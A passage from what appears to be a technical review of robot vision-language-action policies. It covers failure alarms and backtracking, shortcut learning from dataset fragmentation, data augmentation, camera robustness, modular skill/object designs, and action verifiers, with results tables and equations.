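| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Typical warning |
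|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The figures come from 95 test rollouts on familiar LIBERO tasks. A person or a different policy might recover from states where OpenVLA can't.

The best evidence for automatic recovery comes from Landeg and Tambe's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026). They attach a probe similar to SAFE's to an unchanged policy. When the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold, the arm retraces its recent motion, reopening the gripper if it backs up past the point where it grasped an object, and the policy tries again. The table gives success rates on LIBERO's suite of longer tasks, with the same time limit in both columns. SmolVLA is a policy with 450 million parameters.

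| Policy | Alone | With Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

These figures come from five random seeds, three of which Landeg and Tambe also used to choose the settings. On the other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST gained about as much, but $\pi_{0.5}$ gained only 0.7 points instead of 1.6.

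False alarms matter more when the policy rarely fails. On LIBERO-Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ has 124 successes for every failure, so if false alarms spoiled 1% of the successes, the policy would lose more successes than it could gain by rescuing every failure. Backtrack reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the longer tasks by 1.9 points when it used a lower threshold and longer retreats.

All these tests took place in simulation, and the LIBERO scenes were familiar, so the policy could usually produce a motion that works. Backtrack returns the arm to an earlier pose but doesn't put displaced objects back. If a policy is replaying a motion towards where the target used to be, a second attempt will probably end at the same empty spot. To address this problem, *ProbeAct* (2026) extracts the object's position from the policy's activations, detects an empty grasp from the movement of the gripper and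 object, and then overrides the motion. If the extracted position is correct while the arm reaches elsewhere, the network must contain information that its actions don't use. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) also leaves the policy unchanged, but plans a correction before returning control to it.

Podolinsky and colleagues report that combining alarms with steering, which adjusts the policy while it runs, can raise success rates on real robots. Their probe also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a stalled task, so the correction can depend on what went wrong.

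None of these experiments measures how well a robot does when its alarm calls a person for help, but the results from Rogers and colleagues give an idea of that person's workload. At the middle threshold, the alarm would call the person in time to help with about 55% of failures, but also during a quarter of the rollouts that were going to succeed.

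## Broader and more varied training data

Failure detectors do not change the policy. If a policy repeats an old motion because its demonstrations always paired that motion with a particular scene, different training data might prevent the failure. More varied data could teach a policy to handle change in general, or only the particular changes included in the data.

### When the camera angle gives the task away

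*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory has its own robot, camera position and set of tasks, so a policy trained on the whole collection can often tell which tasks are likely from the image, without using the instruction. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task.

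In one simulated test, Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, although picking up the can was a task from a different part of OXE. This ungrounded action fits a version of the replay account in which the scene determines the motion.

To measure the variety in OXE, Xing and colleagues took the first image of each recording and used pretrained networks to turn it into a list of numbers of length 1. For random pairs $x$ and $y$ from the same sub-dataset, they calculated

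$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]},$$

with $t=20$. Two nearly identical images add almost 1 to the average and two very different ones almost 0, so a varied dataset gets a high score. All 27 sub-datasets scored far below the image collections that researchers use to train vision models. Even DROID, which aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential exaggerates such gaps, since raising every squared distance from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the score by about 22,000. The ranking is more informative than the size of the difference. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

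### How variety weakens the shortcut

The formal argument uses two sub-datasets of equal size. Let $u$ be something relevant to the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera view. Within each sub-dataset, $u$ and $v$ are independent, and the sub-datasets share no values of either.

In the combined data, the view reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from. That is one bit of information about the instruction, so the mutual information $I(u,v)$ is 1. The entropy of $u$, which measures how varied it is, equals this one bit plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets, and the same is true of $v$. Dividing the shared information by the average of the two entropies gives

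$$\bar I=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$ is the total variety within the sub-datasets.

If each laboratory has one task and one camera view, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$, so the view reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each laboratory, every entropy is 2 bits, $C=8$ and $\bar I=1/3$. The view still identifies the laboratory and rules out four of the eight tasks, so the shortcut remains, but it is less useful because the policy must now find out which of the other four tasks to do.

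Removing it requires overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on $\bar I$ that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their views and tasks. This holds only if each shared view and task is about equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories use cameras A and B and tasks 1 and 2, but one uses camera A and task 1 each 90% of the time, while the other uses camera B and task 2 each 90% of the time. The overlap is complete, yet 82% of the images from camera A still belong to task 1.

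Xing and colleagues also suspect that networks tend to learn shortcuts based on large, simple differences. OXE's instructions are fairly similar across sub-datasets, while its images differ a lot, which may be why policies trained on it rely on the scene and neglect the instructions.

### Breaking the link between view and task

Xing and colleagues tested the argument on LIBERO by training policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera views. They then tested the policies on positions from one set and views from the other.

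A Diffusion Policy, a small VLA policy called MiniVLA and a fine-tuned $\pi_0$ all failed completely when each of the two training sets had little variety. Widening the range of views within each set, or narrowing the gap between the two ranges, raised all three policies' success rates above zero. The policies usually stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Adding more object positions helped MiniVLA and $\pi_0$, which receive instructions, but not the Diffusion Policy, which doesn't.

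Variety can also make generalization worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of views from two to ten but gave every task its own view, MiniVLA's success on the new combinations fell to zero. Each view now identified a single task, so the extra views strengthened the shortcut.

In a real-robot experiment, Xing and colleagues compared two ways of repairing such data. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on one object filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B, then swapped the cameras. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how strongly the policy tended to carry out the task associated with the camera view.

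| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both views | 0.00 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more interesting remedy because the policy was still never trained on the first two objects from the swapped views. It evidently learned from the third object that the view doesn't determine the task, and applied this to the other two. The artificial images instead added the missing combinations directly to the training data. The third object also came with more real demonstrations, which could explain part of its larger gain, but probably not why the shortcut disappeared completely.

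Swapping objects between images also helped, lowering the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Xing and colleagues didn't measure task success in the simulation test. They also have not shown that such methods work on a collection as large as OXE, or identified which shortcuts policies learn from it.

### Many homes, then a narrow fine-tune

To get variety on a larger scale, Physical Intelligence trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up less than 3% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest included recordings of fixed arms in homes and of various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions, questions or object locations.

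The company then tested the policy on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in the training data. Performance improved with the number of training homes. When trained on data from 104 locations, the policy did about as well as a version that had also trained on the test homes. Performance dropped considerably when the recordings from other types of robot were left out. Leaving out the web data had little effect on overall performance on the chores, but it made the policy worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object.

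$\pi_{0.5}$'s developers tested the policy in new homes, on chores it had already been trained to do. Xing and colleagues see this as a strength, because the developers kept the tasks fixed while systematically varying other things. It also means the tests measure how well the policy generalizes to new rooms and objects, not to new skills.

This broad training doesn't protect the policy from a narrow fine-tune. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO images from the usual outside camera, with the wrist camera hidden. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 91.1% of rollouts from that view but only 16.8% under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* reports the same weakness in NVIDIA's newer GR00T N1.7, which was fine-tuned on a real arm with demonstrations from five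 camera positions. Its success rate fell from 64.7% to 14.7% when the test camera rotated by 15 degrees around the robot's base, and $\pi_0$'s fell from 63.3% to 16.0%.

Fine-tuning may erase some of what a policy learned from varied data, or the policy may never have learned anything that applies to the new set-up. Either way, the fine-tuning data matter a great deal, and most remedies tested so far focus on that stage.

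### RageVLA: moving the motion with the object

Fei and colleagues replayed recorded motions unchanged, so their retraining data had no moved targets. Singh and Kanjilal get around this by changing the motion to match the object's new place. They cut each LIBERO demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and tie each phase to one object. If $T_e$ is the gripper's pose in the demonstration, $T_o$ the object's old pose and $\tilde T_o$ its new one, the new gripper pose is

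$$\tilde T_e=\tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e.$$

The term $T_o^{-1}T_e$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object. Multiplying it by $\tilde T_o$ keeps that relation at the new location, so if a bottle moves 20 centimetres to the left and turns 90 degrees, the approach moves and turns with it. Short connecting motions join the phases. Singh and Kanjilal then run every new motion in the simulator and keep only those that complete the task.

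In about 70% of attempts, they place the objects and fixtures at random across the whole table, and in the rest they use smaller moves. They also transplant tasks onto other table surfaces and into other LIBERO scenes that already contain exactly one of every object the instruction names. Each instruction gets 20 paraphrases. This turned 6,500 human demonstrations into 132,610 training trajectories.

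The policy also receives a list of objects and their positions. A small network finds each object in the outside camera's image and estimates its height. The camera's known position and lens settings define a line from the camera through the object's point in the image, and the object lies where the line reaches the estimated height. On new layouts, the median error was under 3 millimetres.

At test time, therefore, the positions come from the camera, not the simulator's internal records. But the simulator supplied this network's training labels, and the network recognises only LIBERO's objects. A real robot would need labels from another source. It would also need an accurately calibrated camera, since an unnoticed knock to the camera would shift every estimated position. LIBERO-PRO doesn't test for such shifts because it leaves the camera in place.

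To check whether the policy uses the list, Singh and Kanjilal listed each object at another object's position and left the images unchanged. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the objects were in their original places, where a memorised motion should have worked best. This is good evidence that RageVLA doesn't just replay motions, but it also shows a new risk. If the perception network gets the bottle's position wrong, the arm will probably go to the wrong place. Removing the list did no harm in the original layouts but lowered success from 96.5% to 69% when objects had swapped places.

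Whether this training anticipates LIBERO-PRO depends partly on what counts as anticipating it. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts or instructions from the benchmark, and their rules are more general than its tests. But random placement can produce the swapped layouts of the position test, and the environment test moves tasks to a living-room table, a surface also in their training data. The individual test scenes are new to the policy, but the kinds of change are mostly familiar.

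The only kind of change that Singh and Kanjilal left out was to the colours and textures of objects. On LIBERO-PRO tests that did change these, the smaller version of RageVLA averaged 72%, against 96% for $\pi_{0.5}$. On the longer tasks, it scored 45%, against 92%. Learning to cope with movement didn't make the policy robust to a new appearance.

Training a policy on a kind of change didn't always make it succeed under that change either. With moved objects, the smaller RageVLA scored 94% on LIBERO-Object but 36% on LIBERO-Goal, slightly below $\pi_{0.5}$'s 38%. Singh and Kanjilal don't test the varied data and the position list separately, so it isn't clear which matters more or why the two suites differ so much.

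### Moved cameras: train the policy or correct the image

A moved camera changes the image but not the correct action. Huang and colleagues build this directly into training. They reset the simulator to a saved moment in a demonstration and render it twice, once from the usual camera and once from a moved one. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ receives both images with the same half-finished action chunk and predicts a velocity for each, $v_0$ and $v_p$. The usual flow-matching loss pulls both towards the same target $u$, and an extra term penalises any difference between them:

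$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\big(\|v_0-u\|^2+\|v_p-u\|^2\big)+\lambda\|v_p-v_0\|^2.$$

If $\bar v$ is the average of the two predictions and $\delta$ is half their difference, the first part equals $\|\bar v-u\|^2+\|\delta\|^2$. Ordinary training on paired images therefore already penalizes disagreement, and the extra term increases the weight of that penalty by a factor of about 2.8 in Huang and colleagues' settings.

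The scores under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes were as follows.

| Fine-tuning of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 16.8% |
| Paired images, no extra term | 79.8% |
| Paired images with the extra term | 87.2% |
| Extra term comparing images of different moments | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding images taken by moved cameras, whose positions came from the same range as those in the test. To that extent, the method works by training on the kind of change it is tested on. The extra term adds 7.4 points, and the last row shows that this gain depends on comparing views of the same moment.

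In a harder test, Huang and colleagues withheld some camera positions from training. The extra term still helped beyond the trained range when the camera moved sideways around the table, changed its distance or turned. It did worse than ordinary training when the camera was higher than in any training image, and it lowered success from the usual view.

On a real robot, they trained with three cameras and tested with one camera in three new positions. Success rose from 48 to 67 out of 90 rollouts, while the two methods did about equally well from the trained positions, at 80 and 79. What the policy learned carried over to new viewpoints, but only to moderately different ones and on only three tasks. The policy still failed the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, in 16 of 30 rollouts from the new positions.

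Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and alter its input. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo et al., 2026) uses a separate network that takes the current images and generates what the training cameras would have seen. The network has 171 million parameters and takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough to run before each decision. When the outside camera was moved, this method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success on LIBERO from 69.9% to 94.5%, and from 45.0% to 92.5% for the largest moves.

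Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on images from many camera positions gave 87.2% in the same tests. Huang and colleagues' best score is the same only by coincidence, since they hid the wrist camera and used different camera positions. But when Heo and colleagues fine-tuned on varied views of only one task, success from new views fell on the other nine tasks in the suite.

With AnyCamVLA, the image network handles the new view instead of the policy, so this network needs suitable training data too. Before Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the network on simulated scenes, the policy's success rate on the longer LIBERO tasks was 33.2% with the network and 49.0% without it. The network's training data are much easier to collect than demonstrations because they consist of images without robot actions, and the same network can serve several policies. For the fixed-camera tests on a real robot, Heo and colleagues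 used the original network, trained on videos of house interiors, and report success rates close to those from the training view, with ten rollouts per task.

The method requires the exact positions of both the old and the new camera, so it suits deliberate camera moves better than accidental knocks. Heo and colleagues put printed markers on the table to track the position of the handheld cameras in their demonstrations. The network also has to fill in any part of the scene that the current cameras can't see, and they report that it can fail when large areas are hidden. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* avoids calibration by having the policy estimate the camera's position, which raised $\pi_0$'s success rate after a 15-degree rotation from 16.0% to 29.3%.

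### Learning from failed attempts

All these methods train the policy only on correct actions. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) lets the policy make mistakes in simulation and trains it on the results. The paper calls this failure-boundary learning, after the boundary between errors the policy can still correct and those that lead to failure.

They first fine-tune the policy on 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. They generate the simulated ones from five recordings by shifting segments of motion along with the objects, much as RageVLA does. Then they run the policy in a "digital twin", a simulated version of the real workspace, with 128 copies running in parallel. The simulator tracks the exact position of everything, so it can record how far each attempt got.

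For a pick-and-place task, reaching the block is worth 0.10, grasping it 0.25, carrying it 0.20 and placing it 0.45. An attempt that drops the block halfway through the carrying phase earns $0.10+0.25+0.5\times0.20=0.45$. The phase in which it failed gets a reward $r$ of 0, and the completed phases get the total, 0.45. The training label is

$$y=2r-1,$$

so it is −1 for the carrying phase and −0.1 for the reach and grasp. The method thus discourages the actions around the drop strongly and the earlier ones only slightly. Earlier phases get a positive label only if the whole attempt earned more than 0.5, which in this task means that the block had nearly reached the coaster. Successful attempts get labels close to 1, with a small deduction for being slow.

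The label then has to change a flow-matching head. During these practice runs, the sampler adds a little random noise at each refinement step, so the half-finished chunk moves in a slightly different direction from the one the network predicted. If the label is positive, training shifts the predicted velocity towards the direction the chunk actually took, and if it is negative, away from it. To do this, Chen and colleagues compare the updated velocity $v$ with its mirror image around the old one:

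$$v^{\pm}=v^{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v-v^{\text{old}}),\qquad \mathcal L=\log\!\big(1+e^{\,y(E^+-E^-)/2}\big).$$

$E^+$ and $E^-$ measure each version's error in predicting the step the chunk took, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. When $y$ is positive, the loss falls if $v^+$ predicts that step better than $v^-$, and when $y$ is negative, it falls if $v^-$ predicts it better. Continued training on real demonstrations keeps the policy from forgetting them.

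Chen and colleagues tested the result on a real arm with three tasks: placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and inserting a plug with about 3 millimetres of clearance. In the "changed" condition, they altered the tablecloth, background and lighting. They also randomised the objects' positions. Each figure for $\pi_{0.5}$ covers 90 rollouts.

| Training | Familiar | Changed |
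|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8% | 52.2% |
| 100 real demonstrations | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 56.7% | 41.1% |
| The same, then practice with PPO | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| The same, then failure-boundary learning | 84.4% | 72.2% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that here learned only from whether each attempt succeeded, accounts for most of the gain. In the changed condition, the last two rows differ by four rollouts out of 90, which could easily be chance. When Chen and colleagues gave PPO their phase-by-phase rewards, it reached 70.0%. Practice in simulation clearly helped, but there is only weak evidence that locating the failure adds much on the real robot.

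Fifty extra demonstrations improved success in the changed condition by only 2.2 points. Like ACT's drop on ALOHA when objects moved, this suggests that more recordings of the same kind help little with unfamiliar layouts. Adding the simulated demonstrations without practice seems to have made the policy worse, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The policy had already trained on random object positions in the simulated demonstrations and practice runs, so randomising them again is less of a test of novelty than it appears. The new tablecloth, background and lighting are more likely to have been new to the policy, but Chen and colleagues changed them together with the positions and report only the combined result.

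Chen and colleagues found better evidence that the policy learned to recover from its own errors. They restored saved moments from 192 failed simulated attempts and ran the policy repeatedly from each, as Rogers and colleagues did to find OpenVLA's point of no return. After training, the policy's chance of recovery fell below half 31 steps later than before. Its recovery rate rose by 21.3 percentage points near that boundary, but by only 3.8 points well past it. The policy had become better at correcting fairly small errors but remained poor at rescuing attempts that had gone badly wrong.

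This kind of practice covers only the failures the simulator can produce. Some of the remaining real-world failures occurred where the single camera couldn't show how far away an object was. Each new task also needs simulated versions of its objects and about two hours of work to define the phases. None of the three tasks included a missing target, so the policy had no chance to learn when to stop reaching.

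## Separating what to do from how to move

With more varied training data, one network still determines both what to reach for and how to move the arm there. Another remedy is to split these tasks between two components. One selects the target, or the side on which to pass an obstacle, and the other generates the motion. A skill learned with one object might then work with another. If the first component must select one route, the second may also be less likely to generate a path that falls between two possible routes.

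Policies separate what to do from how to move to different degrees. In $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, a vision-language model predicts a short subtask in words before the action head produces any motion.

### w²VLA: a skill and an object

Tsagkas and colleagues designed w²VLA ("where-what-VLA") to take commands in two parts, a skill and an object. "Rotate the banana by 90 degrees" becomes "rotate 90°" and "banana". For a vaguer request, such as clearing the table, a general vision-language model writes a sequence of these commands, using only skills the policy learned in training.

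The two parts reach the action component separately. A frozen vision-language network turns the object's name into a vector $w$ and each patch $i$ of the camera image into a vector $V_i$. Comparing them gives a heatmap of where the object probably is:

$$m_i=\frac{\exp(V_i\cdot w/0.05)}{\sum_j \exp(V_j\cdot w/0.05)}.$$

Dividing the similarities by 0.05 sharpens the heatmap, so a patch whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about seven times its weight. The skill becomes a single vector. The action network starts from the arm's recent states and adjusts them using a summary of the image, then the heatmap, then the skill. It outputs one fixed chunk of actions by regression, so it uses no latent noise.

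The image summary could undermine the separation, because the network might recognise a banana and infer the skill from that. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore hide the image features half the time during training. In one test, transfer to new pairings scored 94.4% with this masking and 58.3% without it.

They ran four such tests on a small real arm. Each test used two objects and two skills, with 16 demonstrations of each trained pairing. In one, the arm learned to rotate a carrot and move a banana back 5 centimetres, and then had to rotate the banana and move the carrot. A rollout earned one point each for choosing the right object, using the right skill and completing the task. OTTER is another small policy with a frozen vision-language network.

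| Policy | Trained pairings | Swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |

A policy that always found the right object but did the wrong thing with it would score 33%, close to what $\pi_{0.5}$ and OTTER scored. In most of these rollouts, they reached the right object but carried out the skill that training had paired with it. This is unusually direct evidence of replay, since the scoring recorded what the arm did as well as whether it succeeded. The object triggered the old motion even though its position varied. But a policy can easily learn such associations from 32 demonstrations per test, and each pairing had only six rollouts.

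### Which failures the split removes

Tsagkas and colleagues also trained w²VLA on all forty LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes one aspect of a scene at a time. The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for $\pi_{0.5}$ come from another group.

| Change | w²VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| Wording | 88.6 | 86.5 |
| Sensor noise | 88.1 | 86.7 |
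| Background | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Light | 87.0 | 96.1 |
| Layout | 67.3 | 86.0 |
| Starting pose | 59.9 | 76.6 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 72.0 |
| Total | 69.7 | 84.6 |

These scores are an upper bound for w²VLA because it received the objects' true outlines from the simulator. The frozen network can't find LIBERO's objects, some of which are plain coloured boxes. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, the peak of its heatmap missed the target in all 3,775 time steps that Tsagkas and colleagues checked.

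The wording score is a poor measure of language understanding. The policy received the skill and object strings prepared for the original tasks, so rewording the instructions didn't change its input. A robot in use would need another model to translate each instruction into these strings, and this test doesn't measure that model's mistakes. The score under sensor noise is also hard to interpret, because the simulator's outlines stay perfect when fog covers the image, but a heatmap computed from that image might not.

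The layout result is more informative. Success fell by 21 points even though the outlines marked moved targets correctly, so marking the target's rough location clearly isn't enough. Tsagkas and colleagues conclude that the action component has trouble adapting its motion to new positions. However, the outlines were coarse, on a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and the layout test also includes scenes with extra objects.

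The split itself causes failures when the camera is moved. The action component has learned which part of the image corresponds to which place on the table. After the move, the outline still covers the right object, but that part of the image now shows a different place on the table, so the outline directs the arm to the wrong place. OTTER, which uses the same frozen network but no heatmap, still had a 49% success rate with the moved camera.

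The separation therefore helps when the wording or appearance changes but the learned motion still fits, and helps much less when the arm needs a new motion. None of the tests removed the target object, and the heatmap offers no obvious protection when it is missing. The heatmap's weights always add up to 1, so some patch gets the highest weight even if the object isn't there.

### H-VLA: predicting the next grasp

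*H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task differently. Its first component predicts a "key-action", the pose and gripper state that the arm should have at the next important moment. The training labels come automatically from the demonstrations. For example, if the gripper closes at step 40 and opens at step 90, and the recording ends at step 120, the target is the grasping pose until step 40, the release pose until step 90 and the final pose after that.

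The second component, the Motion Planning Model, receives the key-action, image features and the arm's current pose, and generates 16 movements at a time. A long reach takes several rounds.

The name "planner" is misleading because H-VLA's planner is a diffusion network that imitates demonstrations. A conventional motion planner searches for a path between two poses and rejects any path that hits an obstacle or exceeds a joint limit, but Peng and colleagues describe no collision or joint-limit constraints. The key-action is just another input to the network, so the path isn't guaranteed to end there. The key-action predictor and the planner both turn continuous noise into an output, so the predictor could produce a pose between two good grasps, and the planner could produce a path between two good routes.

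H-VLA nevertheless did well when objects moved. Peng and colleagues tested it on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up two bottles, hand a bottle from one arm to the other, and lift a pot. All the policies learned from the same 150 demonstrations. The table gives the average success rate across the three tasks, based on 60, 90 and 78 rollouts per policy.

| Policy | Familiar | New positions | New scenes or objects |
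|---|---|---|---|
| H-VLA | 93% | 83% | 66% |
| $\pi_0$ | 83% | 31% | 44% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 82% | 31% | 50% |

With new positions, H-VLA led by a wide margin on every task. In new scenes, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ lifted the pot in 13 and 12 of 18 rollouts, compared with 11 for H-VLA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear that the split explains H-VLA's lead, because H-VLA also expresses every pose relative to the outside camera and has its own training data mixture and schedule. Peng and colleagues removed these features one after another in SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots.

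| Version | Google robot, standard scenes | Google robot, varied scenes | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Without the mixed data and two-stage training | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| Also without camera-based poses | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Also without key-actions | 56% | 60% | 54% |

Key-actions helped in the standard scenes and on the WidowX robot, but not in the varied scenes. Camera-based poses mattered more on the Google robot. The real-robot tests included no such comparison, so the gain with new positions could come largely from how H-VLA represents poses, which requires knowing where the camera is. The outside camera stayed in place during those tests, so they don't show whether H-VLA avoids w²VLA's failure when the camera is moved.

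### Building physical constraints into the motion

Soh and Lim suggest two ways to make a learned policy respect constraints. One is to adjust each proposed action to the nearest valid one, for instance with a low-level controller that uses touch. The other is to let the network choose only among valid motions. In their mug example, the network could choose the grasp's height and its angle around the mug, and a formula could supply the other five numbers that describe the grasp. This would prevent many slightly misplaced grasps, provided the robot knew exactly where the mug was.

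Planning can also constrain the training data. *InternVLA-M1* (2025), which presents another VLA policy, generated 244,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes and kept only motions that completed the task in a physics simulation. But a network trained only on valid motions can still generate invalid ones, as Soh and Lim's toy experiment showed.

### How a discrete choice removes the seam

Soh and Lim's proof that some actions must fall between modes depends on continuity, which a discrete choice breaks. Suppose that, at the kitchen island, the head first draws the word "left" or "right" and then draws noise to generate a path. Gradual changes to the noise can turn one left-hand path into another, but no series of tiny changes turns the word "left" into "right". The probability of an invalid action becomes

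$$H=P(\text{left})\,H_{\text{left}}+P(\text{right})\,H_{\text{right}},$$

where $H_{\text{left}}$ and $H_{\text{right}}$ are the probabilities of an invalid path after each choice. Both can be zero even if the policy uses both sides equally often.

This works only if the choice separates all the modes. If a chair divides the left-hand side into two routes, "left" still covers two modes. The motion network also has to follow the choice, and the choice has to last long enough, because a robot that chose again with every chunk could start left and then turn right, into the island. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) studies which choices a planner needs. In its framework, symbols divide a problem into smaller ones that continuous optimisation can solve, and a task is harder when more of its discrete structure has to remain explicit.

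*Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (Høeg, Vaaler et al., 2025) generates a symbolic plan and the robot's motion together. The planner starts with random noise for the motion and masked tokens for the plan. At each step, a single network removes some of the noise and reveals some of the tokens. During training, the amount of noise and the number of masked tokens vary independently, so the network learns to infer the motion from the plan and vice versa. Training requires demonstrations paired with matching symbolic plans.

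Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so the theorem's continuity premise no longer holds. A mismatch is still possible if the planner reveals a token after most of the motion is determined. Fixing the plan in advance should reduce this risk, and a user can do this by specifying, for example, which of three boxes the robot should move first.

A failure in a block-sorting task motivated this design. A motion-only diffusion planner generated trajectories that left three blocks unsorted, even though every demonstration ended with them sorted. That counts as a plan hallucination, but it differs slightly from the failure in Soh and Lim's theorem because the robot could have moved each block safely to the wrong place.

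VFP, the variational flow-matching policy of Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VFP*, addresses the averaging of different motions. The problem is easiest to see in a flow-matching head that takes a single refinement step. For a given observation, the ideal velocity at the start points from the noise $A^0$ to the average demonstrated action, so one full step gives

$$A^0+v=A^0+\big(\mathbb{E}[A^1]-A^0\big)=\mathbb{E}[A^1].$$

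This is the same average that plain regression gives. Taking more steps can avoid this averaging, because the path from noise to action can then bend towards one mode.

VFP first draws a hidden variable $z$, which should indicate the mode, and then generates an action with a flow-matching decoder made of several "expert" networks. The benefit follows from splitting the variance of the possible velocities:

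$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(v\mid z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[v\mid z]).$$

Suppose the velocity is $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right, with equal probability, so the total variance is 1. If $z$ determines the side, the first term is zero and the decoder has only one velocity to predict.

But $z$ is continuous in Zhai and colleagues' formulation, so it acts as additional latent noise and doesn't violate the continuity premise by itself. The experts could violate the premise if the policy uses exactly one at a time, but the seam remains if the policy blends their outputs with smoothly changing weights.

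Soh and Lim cite both designs as suggestive support for discrete choices because both performed better than their baselines. VFP's main result is a 49% relative gain in simulated task success over standard flow-based policies. Success could rise because the policy produces fewer invalid actions, but also because it picks better routes or grasps more precisely. A more direct test would count invalid actions with and without the discrete choice. The benefit of a discrete choice may also be small for policies that use only one mode, as many of those in Pan and colleagues' study did.

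### The case for training everything together

Any interface between components discards information. H-VLA's labels depend on the gripper opening or closing, so they miss important moments in pouring water, pushing a chair or opening a drawer. When Tsagkas and colleagues gave w²VLA unfamiliar objects, it carried out the right skill every time but completed the task less often, because some objects needed a different motion. The word "pick" and a location don't specify how holding a bottle differs from holding a mug.

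*InternVLA-M1* argues that older modular systems are hard to extend because they divide up tasks with hand-written rules. Its model still separates where to act from how to act, but trains both parts together. The vision-language part learns to locate objects and passes a set of learned vectors to the action head, instead of a single point or word. During joint training, errors in the actions also adjust the vision-language part, at reduced strength. Training the model to locate objects raised success by 14.6 and 17 percentage points on SimplerEnv's two robots and by 4.3 points on LIBERO, compared with the same model without that training. The comparison shows that learning to locate objects helps, but not that joint training is better than a strict split.

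The other objection is that a wrong choice of what to do can lead to a competent motion towards the wrong thing. RageVLA's failures when given a wrong list of object positions are probably an example. H-VLA may be vulnerable too, because its motion component is trained with correct key-actions but uses predicted ones at run time, so it isn't trained to recover from a bad prediction. Soh and Lim also warn that if a planner chooses the mode, avoiding hallucinations depends on the planner.

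An explicit choice is at least easier to inspect before the arm moves. w²VLA has a fixed list of skills, so software can reject a command for a skill that isn't on the list. A command that names the wrong object would still pass this check.

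## Checking and steering actions before they are executed

Checking a command against a list of skills can't catch a badly aimed motion, because that requires examining the action itself. A robot with a generative policy can sample several actions and choose among them with a verifier, which is a model or check that accepts, rejects or ranks proposed actions. Other methods steer the policy's computation so that it produces a better action. Both approaches work without retraining the policy and act before the arm moves, whereas a failure alarm interrupts a rollout already under way.

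### VeriSpace: choosing among eight actions

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSpace*, describe a verifier that works with several existing policies. At each decision:

1. The policy samples eight candidate actions from the same images and instruction.
2. The verifier receives the instruction, the outside camera's image and a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the image. The camera's known position and lens settings turn each of these points into a location in three-dimensional space.
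3. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters scores each candidate. Its training teaches it to locate the relevant objects, describe their present and intended arrangement, and judge whether the action brings the two closer.
4. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score.

VeriSpace ranks actions but never rejects them all, so if all eight candidates are bad, the robot executes a bad one.

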